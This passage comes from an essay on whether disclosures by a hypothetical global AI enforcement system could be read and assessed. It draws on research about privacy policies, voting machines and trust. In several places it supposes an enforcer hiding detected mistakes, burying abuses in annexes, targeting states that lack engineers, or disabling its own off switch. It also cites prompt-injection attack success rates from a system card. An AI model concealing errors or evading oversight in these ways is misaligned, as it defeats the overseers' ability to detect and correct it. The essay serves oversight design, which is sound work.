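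The annual number of websites is the weakest part of the estimate. People probably return to many of the same sites over a year, which would lower the total, although McDonald and Cranor think their estimate may be conservative. Half as many websites would still mean 122 hours of reading a year, so the argument would hardly change. *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* (Tkacik, 2017) quotes a remark that even Cranor, who studies these policies, doesn't spend 244 hours a year reading them.

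Ten minutes is also only the time it takes to read the words. In an online study with 212 participants, McDonald and Cranor gave each person one of six policies and five multiple-choice questions, such as whether the website used cookies. The median time to find the answers ranged from 18 to 26 minutes, depending on the policy. Difficult language may be part of the reason. McDonald, Reeder and colleagues note in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* that most policies require a college reading level.

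These figures describe individual web users in 2008, and a government ministry's situation is different from that of someone buying a book. They still show how repetition makes a reasonable demand impossible to meet. Almost anyone could spend ten minutes reading a policy that mattered to them, but very few people could do that for 1,462 policies.

### When an explanation hides the mistake

A disclosure can also fail people who have time to look at it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found that showing people the inner workings of a simple statistical model on a single screen could make them worse at noticing a large mistake by the model.

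The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model, which multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results. Each bathroom, for example, added $350,000. Some participants saw these fixed numbers, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the predictions were the same for nearly all of them, so the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to how they had presented the model.

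In the first experiment, people who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though participants would have done better, on average, by copying the model. The experiment also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high because it ignored the odd ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who could see the workings, including the $350,000 the model added for each bathroom, stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth to resemble those in the rest of the country, gave the same result.

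In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates for all twelve apartments before they saw the model, and the effect disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, seeing the model's workings again made people worse at correcting it. Estimates improved with the warning, and there was no longer a significant difference between people who saw the workings and people who didn't.

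Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the strange apartment because they were overloaded with the model's numbers. The fourth experiment supports this by ruling out another explanation. In the first two, participants guessed the model's prediction before giving their own price, and those who guessed well might have stuck to a figure that was too high. The fourth experiment dropped that step, and the effect persisted. However, the participants were members of the public who earned at most $2.50 for a session, and they did one task with a very simple model. An engineer looking for faults might do better. Current AI systems can also explain themselves in ordinary sentences and answer follow-up questions, and an experiment from 2018 couldn't test whether that makes errors easier or harder to spot.

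Both remedies would be easy to try on an enforcer, though warnings are more difficult to get right. In the shutdown case, the ministry's engineers could have studied their own meters and written down what they thought the chips were doing before they read the enforcer's reasons. The researchers knew where to put the red message because they had chosen apartments that the model would get wrong. An enforcement AI could flag a data centre that looked unlike those in its training data, but it couldn't flag mistakes it hadn't detected, and it might have reasons not to report the ones it had.

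### The length of a system card

A system card, in which an AI company describes a new model's abilities and safety test results, is probably the closest thing today to an enforcer's technical file. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, is 244 pages long, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026). The document covers only one model from one company, yet reading it carefully at two to three minutes a page would take about 8 to 12 hours, without checking anything.

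The document has a six-page table of contents and serves very different readers. A legislator would want to know that, around page 15, Anthropic concludes that the model does not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. A company installing the model would want the table on page 235, which covers attackers who hide malicious instructions in material that the model reads while operating a computer. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once for about 21% of its goals when the model used extended reasoning, and extra safeguards did not lower that figure. Two pages near the end list patterns for web addresses that Anthropic blocked during one test, which matter mainly to someone trying to reproduce it.

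Later cards have not been much shorter. The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review whose author admits to skipping parts. Reading the whole card would take about 11 to 16 hours. Don't Worry About the Vase's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* puts the September card at more than 200 pages. Another model followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). After reviewing so many other cards, Mowshowitz focuses on what is new in this one (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

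Together, these reviews mention at least seven Anthropic cards from April to November. If each had only 200 pages, reading them all would take 47 to 70 hours. Besides the overload problem in each card, the series has an accumulation problem, which would remain even if Anthropic wrote every page well. A reader who reads only the changes has to trust that the company has pointed them all out.

Anthropic has made the cards easier to use in one respect by opening the September card with an executive summary. On the second page, it reports that it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anyone can take that in within a minute. But the summary was written by the company being judged, and readers would still need the evidence behind the rating to judge whether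 "low" is right.

### What better design could fix

Better design could solve much of the overload problem for an enforcer's readers. A short summary could list the main changes, a standard table could let readers compare countries, and a search by date and place could find the records of a particular shutdown. Plain wording would help governments that lack specialists. Most of these ideas are sensible but unproven, and the apartment experiments are a reason to test them on people who have to find a real error, instead of asking readers whether they like the layout.

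Better design can also ease accumulation if it reduces the total amount people have to read. If every website in McDonald and Cranor's estimate had replaced its policy with a summary that took one minute to read, the annual total would have fallen from 244 hours to about 24, but no website could have achieved this alone. Disclosures about an enforcement AI would be easier to limit than the 50 mortgage forms, because one body would publish them all and a treaty could cap how much governments had to read each month. Governments would read a short report, and the complete records would stay available. Somebody other than the enforcer should choose what goes into that report, since an enforcer with something to hide could bury it in an annex while complying with every disclosure rule.

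Recipients have limited time to read disclosures, however good the documents are. Suppose the small state's two engineers each work 1,600 hours a year, and the enforcer publishes a report as long as the Mythos Preview card every week. Reading each report carefully once would take roughly 420 to 630 hours a year, which the ministry could manage if it gave up some other work. Daily reports would take about 3,000 to 4,500 hours, and the two engineers have only 3,200 between them. They would also have to handle test-ban data, company system cards and their ordinary duties, and limiting the enforcer's reports would not reduce that work.

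A government whose own data centres are running normally has little reason to spend even the 420 hours. It will probably start reading seriously on the day its chips shut down, and will then need records from months earlier that it ignored when they came out. For such a government, keeping old records available, unaltered and easy to search matters more than making each report readable on the day it is published.

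## How few capable readers are enough?

A government that never opens the enforcer's reports might still benefit from them if somebody else does. Similarly, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen protects every customer, including those who ignore the hygiene grade in the window. A few readers might therefore be enough, and a discloser might behave well even with no readers if it expects some. Economists, political scientists and psychologists have each made a version of this argument, but their versions require very different numbers of readers.

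### The informed minority

Schwartz and Wilde (1979), in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, argue that lawmakers should ask whether enough customers compare offers to make sellers compete, not whether the typical customer is well informed. In a mass market, a seller usually can't tell careful shoppers from careless ones, and writing separate contracts for them would cost too much. The seller therefore has to offer everyone the same price and terms it offers to win the careful shoppers.

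Their example is a market for clothes dryers. Each dryer costs a shop $200, the competitive price is $400, which just covers the shop's fixed costs as well, and no customer will pay more than $500. Suppose one shop raises its price to $500. It loses every customer who also visits a cheaper shop, but it makes $300 instead of $200 on each of the others. The increase pays only if the shop keeps more than two thirds of its customers. If at least a third of customers compare shops, then, no shop gains by overcharging. In general, the share of comparison shoppers, X, has to satisfy

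X ≥ 1 − F / (s × (P − c))

where F is a firm's fixed costs, s is its most efficient level of output, P is the most that customers will pay and c is the cost of one more unit. With fewer comparison shoppers, some firms can live off the uninformed, and with very few, prices bunch near the monopoly level.

Schwartz and Wilde cite surveys in which at least 35% of people buying such appliances visited two or more shops. The one-third threshold varies with costs, and comparing contract terms is harder than comparing prices. They also mention two earlier guesses about the share of borrowers who must be cost-conscious to police lenders. A US senator said 10% and a national commission said between a third and a half, but neither justified the figure.

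The share of shoppers who read software licences is far below any of these numbers. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. In a 2009 version of the paper, they estimated that adding one buyer-friendly term, on maintenance and support, would cost a seller more than losing every shopper who had opened the licence. They thought this would probably hold even with ten to a hundred times as many readers. Making the licences easier to find doesn't seem to help much either, as Marotta-Wurgler told NYU Law Magazine.

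This is strong evidence against the informed-minority hypothesis in one market. Software licences may still be fair, because sellers may also worry about their reputations, as Bakos and colleagues point out.

A single reader can still matter if the aim is to find something. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* describes a licence in which the company PC Pitstop hid an offer of a reward for reading it. Four months passed before a user claimed the $1,000 prize. One reader in four months puts no commercial pressure on a company, but one would have been enough to challenge an abusive clause if a court had been willing to listen.

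The assumption that sellers can't tell their customers apart would also fail for an enforcement AI, because it would know which government it was dealing with. It could follow the rules closely in countries with large technical agencies and less closely elsewhere, in which case the careful readers would protect only themselves.

### Fire alarms

Oversight can also rely on complaints instead of lost customers. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguish two ways for the US Congress to watch government agencies. (This is Thomas Schwartz, not the Schwartz cited on clothes dryers.) In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list reading documents, commissioning studies, making field observations and holding hearings as examples. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens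 and interest groups monitor the agencies and complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that Congress has good reason to prefer fire alarms, because patrols are expensive and the people an agency harms already have a motive to watch it.

This suits the small state in the invented shutdown case fairly well, since it has little reason to read the enforcer's reports until its own chips shut down. The community groups that used mortgage data against American banks worked similarly, and they needed far fewer than a third of all borrowers.

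But people can only raise an alarm about harm they notice. Rejected job applicants in New York rarely knew that software had assessed them, so they hardly ever complained. If an enforcer secretly tolerated a violation by a favoured country, that country would keep quiet and the others might never find out. Someone therefore needs to check disclosures about favours routinely, without waiting for a complaint.

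Somebody also has to act on the alarm. Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes on political science, summarises McCubbins, Noll and Weingast as arguing that fire alarms depend on whether politicians can credibly threaten to punish the agency. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, another critic of the theory expects members of Congress to worry about oversight only when they have an electoral incentive, so that many agencies drift without consequences.

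### Altered ballots

Research on voting machines has directly measured how often affected people report a problem. With a ballot-marking device, the voter makes choices on a touchscreen and the machine prints a paper ballot, which the voter can check before a scanner counts it. If a hacked machine prints the wrong name, a recount of the paper will repeat the error, so security depends on voters noticing it.

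For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues had 241 people vote at mock polling places in two libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They used real voting machines, modified to change one race on every printed ballot. Among the 91 people who received no special prompting, 40% looked at the printout and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. A sign asking voters to check their ballots made no measurable difference, and 11 of the 30 people in that group didn't notice it. The best result, 86%, came from 21 people who carried a list of candidates to vote for. A poll worker also asked them, as they reached the scanner, whether they had carefully reviewed each selection.

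Voters seem able to check their ballots. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum and colleagues, 2022), participants who were required to compare their ballots with a list made 4 errors across 1,440 contests. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) had already concluded that voters can usually check their ballots but seldom do. People who read an enforcement AI's disclosures may lack the ability to check them as well as the habit.

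A low rate of noticing produces surprisingly few complaints. To overturn a winning margin m, an attacker has to flip a share m/2 of the ballots that voters cast, and has to alter extra ones to make up for those that voters correct. If voters report and correct a fraction d of the altered ballots, the share of all voters who complain is

m × d / (2 × (1 − d))

With a margin of 0.5% and the 6.6% rate from the experiment, fewer than one voter in 5,000 would complain about a successful attack. At a rate of 86%, one in 67 would. If officials wanted complaints from 1% of voters before rerunning such an election, voters would have to catch more than 80% of the altered ballots. These figures are optimistic because Bernhard and colleagues assume that the attacker picks ballots at random. A cleverer attacker would target people who seem unlikely to check, much as an enforcer could target countries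 without engineers.

The voters who do notice a change have to convince somebody else. In the Ann Arbor study, 44 people reported a discrepancy in the exit survey, and five of them thought it might have been their own mistake. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, point out that a voter can't prove what they touched on the screen, because nobody else saw it. They imagine machines that alter 5% of ballots. If 10% of voters check carefully and half of those spot the change, one voter in 400 will ask for a new ballot. Officials couldn't sensibly cancel an election on that evidence, because a few voters could then get any election canceled by lying.

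Appel and colleagues propose two tests for a voting system that would also be good tests for an enforcer's disclosures. A system is "contestable" if a fault that changes the outcome can always produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. It is "defensible" if, when the outcome is right, officials can produce convincing public evidence that it is, even after a malfunction. If nobody can defend an enforcer against false accusations, it will attract them, and governments will learn to ignore true accusations as well.

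Stark and Xie (2019), in *They may look and look, yet not see*, calculate that neither test votes nor the rate of spoiled ballots can reliably reveal faults in ballot-marking devices that change an outcome. Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, is less pessimistic and thinks election officials can design reasonable audits to gain confidence in the machines.

Voters' complaints have exposed a voting machine fault at least once. In November 2023, machines in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, swapped the printed "yes" and "no" votes for two judges. *Voting machines in one Pennsylvania county flip votes for judges* (WHYY, 2023) reports that voters were the first to notice. The county's incomplete testing had missed the error, and complaints came in on election morning (Spotlight PA, 2023). Officials probably believed the voters so quickly because the fault affected the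 whole county and anyone could reproduce it by voting "yes" on one judge and "no" on the other. If a hacked machine had altered one ballot in 200 at random, nobody could have reproduced the error.

### The expectation of being read

Disclosers sometimes change their conduct even when hardly anyone seems to read what they disclose. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, call this the "telltale heart effect", after the Edgar Allan Poe story about a murderer who confesses because he imagines the police can hear his victim's heart beating under the floor.

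The examples come from menus and household appliances. Most of the studies reviewed found that calorie labels had little or no effect on what customers ordered. But five fast-food chains in places that required the labels added more healthy main dishes than four chains in places that didn't. The change in average calories per main dish did not differ between the two groups, so the improvement may have been mostly for show. The evidence on appliances is somewhat better. Buyers responded weakly to energy labels, but European manufacturers improved their products so much that regulators had to add grades above A. Another case may be the American water suppliers that broke fewer health rules once they had to report to their customers.

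Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that disclosers either feel guilty or overestimate how many people are looking. They doubt the effect will last once sellers learn how little their customers care. They also describe experiments in which advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice after disclosing it, apparently because they felt they had given fair warning.

I̶t would be unwise to rely on this effect for an enforcement AI.

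The enforcer could count the downloads of every file and would soon know which ones nobody opens, and nobody knows whether it would feel anything like guilt. Designers could at least hide the readers from it by having independent organisations keep full copies of the records and serve them to the public. The enforcer then couldn't tell whether anyone had examined a particular shutdown.

### The odds that someone finds an abuse

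Suppose that n people read an enforcer's disclosures independently, and each has a probability r of finding a particular abuse. The chance that they all miss it is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − r)^n

With 200 readers, roughly one for each country, and a 1% chance each, this comes to about 87%.

| Chance that one reader finds the abuse | 20 readers | 200 readers | 2,000 readers |
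|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Twenty good readers do about as well here as 200 mediocre ones. Repeated abuses are also easier to catch. Twenty readers who each have a 1% chance of catching a given abuse would probably miss it, but if the enforcer committed ten similar abuses, they would have an 87% chance of catching at least one. They would have only one chance to catch a single decisive abuse, such as disabling the enforcer's off switch.

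Detection deters only if something follows from it. An enforcer that weighed gains against losses would hold back when

chance of detection × chance that others believe the alarm and act × penalty > gain

If others act on one true alarm in ten, the 87% chance of detection becomes an 8.7% chance of detection followed by action, and the penalty has to be more than 11 times the gain. Adding readers until detection is certain would raise the 8.7% only to 10%, while getting others to act on half of the true alarms would raise it to about 43%. So once an enforcer has a couple of hundred competent readers, it is probably better to spend money on making their findings easy to check than on recruiting more readers.

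False alarms make this harder. Suppose each of the 200 readers also has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting an abuse in any given month. The chance of at least one accusation that month is then 87% if the enforcer behaves perfectly and about 98% if it commits an abuse. A government therefore learns almost nothing from the mere existence of an accusation and has to examine the evidence. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) study when legislators can learn from this sort of oversight, which depends partly on how difficult it is to raise an alarm. An enforcer's charter could require a deposit that the accuser loses if the complaint is frivolous, but this would also discourage poor countries with good complaints.

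The formula also assumes that readers make independent mistakes. If half of all possible abuses involve something no reader understands, and each reader has a 2% chance of finding any given abuse in the other half, the average is still 1%. But the chance that at least one of 200 readers finds an abuse falls from 87% to about 49%, and no number of extra readers can raise it above 50%. Engineers who trained on the same textbooks and use the same search tools could easily share such a blind spot, as could AI auditors with correlated errors. The enforcer may know where the blind spot is, and it chooses where to put an abuse, so a reader's 1% success rate on past mistakes, or on a random sample of the log, may greatly overstate the chance of finding a deliberate abuse.

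### Who would impose the penalty?

Customers can leave a software seller, and Congress can cut an agency's budget, but states may be unable to punish an enforcement AI that is stronger than they are. The penalty in the deterrence formula would then be close to zero, so even perfect detection would deter almost nothing.

If the enforcer needed the states' approval for software updates, or depended on them for electricity, the states could punish it by withholding either, but they would have to agree to do so. Under the MIRI draft, where the United States and China decide by consensus, either could block a penalty for an abuse that suited it, even if all 200 readers had found the same evidence.

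## Does disclosure that people cannot assess build trust?

States that could withhold approval from an enforcer would first have to decide whether it deserved it. Neyman's proposal relies on very strong transparency to reassure the major powers, and many people expect openness to build trust in other institutions too. The philosopher Onora O'Neill disagrees, because she thinks that trust is only worth having when the trusted party deserves it, and that people can't judge this from material they can't assess.

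### Trust and trustworthiness

O'Neill made the argument in the Reith Lectures, a series of BBC radio talks, after British schools, hospitals and government departments had spent years publishing more and more targets and league tables. O'Neill (2002) observes in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that the public reported less trust in such institutions over the same period. This is weak evidence against transparency, since something else could have caused the decline, and O'Neill doubts that polls show whom people really trust. But the rest of her case doesn't depend on the trend.

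*Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) starts from the point that people need trust only where they lack guarantees. Such trust is sometimes misplaced, so it makes little sense to aim simply for more of it. Bernie Madoff, the paper's example, defrauded investors for almost two decades, and his clients would not have benefited from trusting him more. O'Neill wants people to look for evidence that the other party is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. Trust based on such evidence is warranted trust. Reported trust, what people tell a pollster or an experimenter, can be high when warranted trust would be low, and vice versa.

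These judgements have to be specific. O'Neill might trust a schoolteacher to teach a child arithmetic but not citizenship. A government might likewise trust an enforcer to count chips but not to decide which demands in a negotiation amount to extortion.

The evidence must also be accessible, intelligible and assessable to the people meant to use it. In the invented shutdown, the ministry had the file and could follow most of it, but couldn't assess the confidence score. O'Neill uses "transparency" for merely putting content in the public domain, and contrasts it with communication, in which the audience can trace a claim to its source, ask questions and check the answers. Unlike a published file, an enforcement AI could answer questions, but if nobody could check its answers, a dishonest enforcer would only get more chances to persuade people.

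O'Neill thinks deception damages trust more than secrecy does. Patients, for example, trust doctors who keep their records confidential. Publicity can even encourage deception, because employers who know that everyone will read a reference may write something bland instead of true.

In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill separates two purposes of holding institutions to account, which are to give them a reason to behave well and to help outsiders decide whether to trust them. Evidence that serves the first purpose may be useless for the second. The American water reports, for example, seem to have improved suppliers' conduct although many customers could understand little of them. Hospital consent forms may protect doctors from lawsuits, but many patients can't follow them and might trust a doctor more if given a short, honest explanation. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in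 *Trust, accountability and transparency*, argue that demanding fuller and more explicit consent makes these failures worse.

O'Neill's remedy is for institutions to explain themselves to independent people who have the time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. The public would then have to decide whether to trust those people, and she accepts that relying on an adviser is already a form of trust.

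### Reasons the public can follow

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks O'Neill underestimates the harm. In *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), he argues that experts often have reasons that non-experts can't evaluate. Some, such as those used to evaluate a climate model, take years of training to follow even when written out in full. Others are hard to write out at all. An experienced paediatrician can see at a glance from a baby's skin tone, movement and eye contact that it is seriously ill, without applying any rule a parent could check. Experts who have to justify themselves to the public come under pressure to use reasons the public can follow.

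Nguyen describes how this could affect the National Endowment for the Arts, which funds American theatre. Its critics in Congress accused it of mishandling money because the plays it supported had sold few tickets. It takes expertise to judge whether a play is groundbreaking, but anyone can compare ticket sales. The agency might keep choosing plays on merit and invent other reasons for the public, the deception O'Neill worried about. If Congress can check the sales figures, the agency has to limit itself to plays that will sell reasonably well, though it can still pick the best of those. In the worst case, its staff come to treat ticket sales as their goal. Nguyen cites research suggesting that this happened at American law schools, where most administrators seem to have made a magazine's ranking their main aim within a decade of its first publication.

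A crude public measure can also penalise the right policy. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A government that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, and could appear to be failing. Similarly, an enforcement AI that had to publish the number of violations it stopped would have a reason to prefer catching violators to deterring them.

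Nguyen chose stark cases, mostly involving simple numerical measures, so they don't show how often openness does this kind of damage. Nguyen also thinks transparency is worth the damage when the stakes are high and corruption is likely, and an enforcer with power over every state is about as strong a candidate as any. But transparency would still do some damage. Suppose the enforcer's best evidence of a secret training run were a faint pattern across thousands of power readings that nobody could put into words. If the enforcer could act only on reasons a citizen could follow, it would have to ignore the pattern. If it could act on the pattern but had to publish a simple reason, it might make one up.

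### Looking inside

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) questions whether looking inside a system is enough, even for experts. It lists ten limits of transparency, several of which concern the difference between seeing a system and knowing how it works. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had complete access to the system but still couldn't say exactly where the fault lay. A system that keeps learning also changes, so even fully published code and training data describe it at only one moment.

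Ananny and Crawford mainly object that an algorithmic system includes the people and institutions around the software. They recommend looking "across" the system, at how these parts work together. In the shutdown case, an investigator could find out why officials had set the threshold at 0.50, and whether a contractor had neglected the sensors in poorer countries, without inspecting the neural network, which would not reveal either.

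They also argue that people come to understand complex systems partly by interacting with them. An enforcer could let a government submit test cases, such as the original readings with one power measurement changed, and see whether the score rose above the threshold. The ministry's engineers would probably learn more from this than from the weights, though it would also help a violator find out how to stay undetected.

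Ananny and Crawford draw on a theory of truth as something people achieve through their relations with one another and with technology, but an enforcer's designers can accept their practical advice without it. Their technical examples are about a decade old, and researchers now have better tools for studying neural networks, but their point about the surrounding institutions doesn't depend on those tools. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) make a related claim in the subtitle of *Transparent to whom?*, that there can be no algorithmic accountability without a critical audience.

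### Experiments on transparency and trust

Experiments can show whether disclosure raises reported trust. Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency on Trust*, ran similar sets of three experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea. They showed groups of people government information that varied in how complete, favourable and usable it was, then asked them how much they trusted the government organisation. In each set, one experiment was about how officials had reached a decision, one about the content of a policy and one about its results.

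In both countries, transparency had little effect on trust and sometimes reduced it, and the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues attribute the difference to national culture, including how readily people accept unequal power. This is plausible, but the two countries differ in many other ways, and comparing only two countries can't isolate the effect of culture. The experiments also measured only short-term reactions, and people who used an open archive for ten years might respond differently.

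Other results are mixed. Grimmelikhuijsen's *Transparency and trust* calls transparency a "hygiene factor", because people may lose trust in a government that is less open than they expected, but don't gain trust when it is open. Just knowing that records are available doesn't seem to increase trust either. In the two American survey experiments in *Latent transparency and trust in government*, people who learned about their right to request government records trusted agencies no more than others did, and possibly slightly less.

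Giving reasons for a decision has had better results. *Building Trust in Governmental and Educational Authorities in Adolescence* describes experiments with young people in Germany, Italy, Czechia and Serbia. Explaining a decision raised trust in both schools and governments in all four countries. The effects were small to medium, accounting for 1% to 8% of the variation in trust that the other factors left unexplained. Letting citizens or experts have a say worked about as well.

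More explanation doesn't always increase trust, according to René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016). The study tested three levels of transparency in an online course where students graded one another's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for bias. Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they also received an explanation of the grading process. But their trust collapsed when they also saw the raw scores from their peers and the exact adjustment to each one, as The Living Library recounts. For students who got the grade they expected, the level of transparency made no difference.

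The trade publication WARC gives the sample as 103 students, or about 34 for each level if the groups were equal, and only some of those students were disappointed. The result therefore needs replication in a larger study. The students who saw everything may have been overwhelmed, or they may have noticed that their classmates' scores were inconsistent and reasonably concluded that the grade was unreliable. Kizilcec measured whether students trusted the system, which can't show whether it deserved their trust.

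The same problem affects a recent study of AI in journalism. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people around a research campus to read short news articles written or edited with the help of ChatGPT. They excluded six who missed or did not read at least one disclosure, despite instructions to read it first. Nobody saw a disclosure in the first of three sessions. In the other two, some participants saw one line about the use of AI, while others saw a paragraph describing which tasks the AI had done, how people had reviewed the article and where to report errors. Participants could also spend a token to see an article's source, and after each session they decided whether to subscribe to the fictional news outlet.

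| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 30.9% | 41.5% | 45.9% |
| Sessions after which readers subscribed | 50.0% | 43.8% | 27.8% |

Detailed disclosures clearly lowered trust only in lifestyle articles, and made almost no difference to trust in political ones. The overall fall in subscriptions narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant when the detailed disclosure said that AI had done most of the writing. Everyone did the session without disclosures first, so boredom or familiarity with the task may explain some of the differences. Of the 34 remaining participants, 22 still said they preferred the detailed version.

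Prajod and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between transparency and trust. But AI had helped to produce every article, including those in the first session. Readers may have trusted those articles more only because they didn't know this, so some of the later decline could have been a correction. The detailed disclosures also described editorial checks at an outlet that didn't exist, and participants had no way to find this out. Their answers show how they reacted to the wording, which gave them no evidence that the articles were reliable. Checking the source was a more useful response, though participants said they did this more often out of interest than out of doubt.

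Reported trust can also rise when an institution's conduct hasn't changed. Martin, Orr and colleagues (2020), in *Political probity increases trust in government*, found that reading one opinion article about the integrity of politicians increased Americans' trust in government. A persuasive enforcement AI could presumably write such articles in every language. Its designers would therefore do better to test whether people who read its disclosures can tell a well-behaved enforcer from a badly behaved one than to measure reported trust. A disclosure that raised trust equally in both would promote the enforcer without helping people assess it.

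### Voting computers in Germany

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has applied something close to O'Neill's requirement that people be able to check what officials tell them. In the 2005 federal election, about two million Germans voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored votes electronically and kept no paper record that a voter could inspect. Two voters challenged the use of the machines, and in March 2009 the court ruled it unconstitutional.

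The court reasoned that elections in a democracy must be public. Citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without special technical knowledge. When officials count paper ballots by hand, anyone can watch. With the Nedap machines, voters had to trust that the software had recorded their choices correctly, and one programming error or act of fraud could affect many votes. An official body had tested sample machines, but the court held that expert testing couldn't replace citizens' ability to check for themselves.

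The judges still allowed electronic voting if the machines met this standard, for example by also producing a paper record that the voter could see and officials could recount. Citizens could then check the result without understanding the software. The court let the election stand because there was no evidence that the machines had malfunctioned or been manipulated.

The ruling requires that citizens be able to check, but the Ann Arbor voters showed that they may not do so. A paper record is still valuable because a recount can detect software mistakes in counting ballots that voters had checked.

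### Could an enforcer meet the German standard?

The ruling governs German elections and wouldn't bind an international enforcer. But it provides a useful test, because the court required only that citizens be able to check the essential steps, not that they understand everything.

An enforcer could probably let ordinary people check some steps of a shutdown. Anyone can see, for example, that 0.31 is below 0.50. A citizen could confirm that the notice went out before the chips were shut off, and that a named official had approved it. A journalist with no technical training could use a public table of checks to compare countries, but not to tell whether the table was complete.

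The step that produced the score would fail the test, and that step seems essential, since everything after it follows almost mechanically. A plain-language explanation from the enforcer wouldn't fix the problem, because a citizen could understand it but not check it. An expert body that certified the network would be in the same position as the German testers whose approval the court thought insufficient.

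Designers could instead use simpler evidence to confirm the opaque judgement, as with the paper record. The score could be enough to send inspectors to a data centre, but a lasting shutdown would require a finding that local people could witness, such as 200 undeclared chips or a broken seal on a monitored machine. This would also reduce the problem Nguyen describes, because the enforcer could use patterns it couldn't explain to decide where to look.

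The arrangement would have drawbacks. A country could keep its chips running by blocking inspections, unless the rules treated a refusal to admit inspectors as a public finding. Some dangers also develop too quickly to wait for an inspection. An enforcer might need the authority to shut down a suspected pathogen laboratory at once, with the order lapsing after, say, ten days unless inspectors confirmed it, but ten days without electricity could still ruin an innocent laboratory's work. Some violations, such as a training run hidden among thousands of legitimate tasks, may leave no evidence that a layperson could recognise.

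### Aircraft and medicines

A natural objection is that the German standard is too demanding. Passengers board aircraft without being able to inspect the flight software, and patients take pills whose chemistry they don't understand. It would be strange to call all of them irrational. O'Neill similarly observes that nearly everyone uses tap water, medicines and roads, including many people who tell pollsters that they distrust the institutions responsible.

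O'Neill infers trust from this behaviour because people have some choice. Someone who really distrusted the water company could boil the water or buy bottled water. She thinks people's behaviour is poor evidence of trust or mistrust where opting out is hard or impossible. People could not easily opt out of a global enforcer, so decades of quiet compliance would not show that anybody trusted it.

People can reasonably rely on aircraft and medicines largely because of institutions that most of them never think about. Before a company can sell a new medicine, it has to run trials and persuade a regulator that can refuse. Doctors then report side effects, and the regulator can withdraw the medicine. After a plane crash, investigators independent of the manufacturer and the airline look for the cause, and the families can sue. A patient doesn't need to follow any of this in detail, but somebody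 with the necessary skill and no stake in the answer has to be able to say no. A participant in the Dutch focus groups of *Good health checks according to the general public; expectations and criteria* illustrated the need for independence by saying that a shopkeeper who has to rate the shop next door will say its cauliflower is no good.

These institutions sometimes fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the American regulator had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing's staff. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, European regulators followed a day later, and the United States acted only the day after that. Passengers were protected at this stage because several regulators could each keep the aircraft out of their own airspace without anyone else's permission.

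An enforcer would lack most of these protections unless its designers built substitutes. Its failures could be much harder to see than a crash. An airline safety record is meaningful because it covers many millions of flights, but an enforcer could behave well for years and then disable its off switch. An independent licensing body could examine each new version, and several countries could run their own investigation agencies with full access to the records. But no country could suspend the enforcer within its own borders without giving violators a place to hide, so the power to stop it would probably have to be collective.

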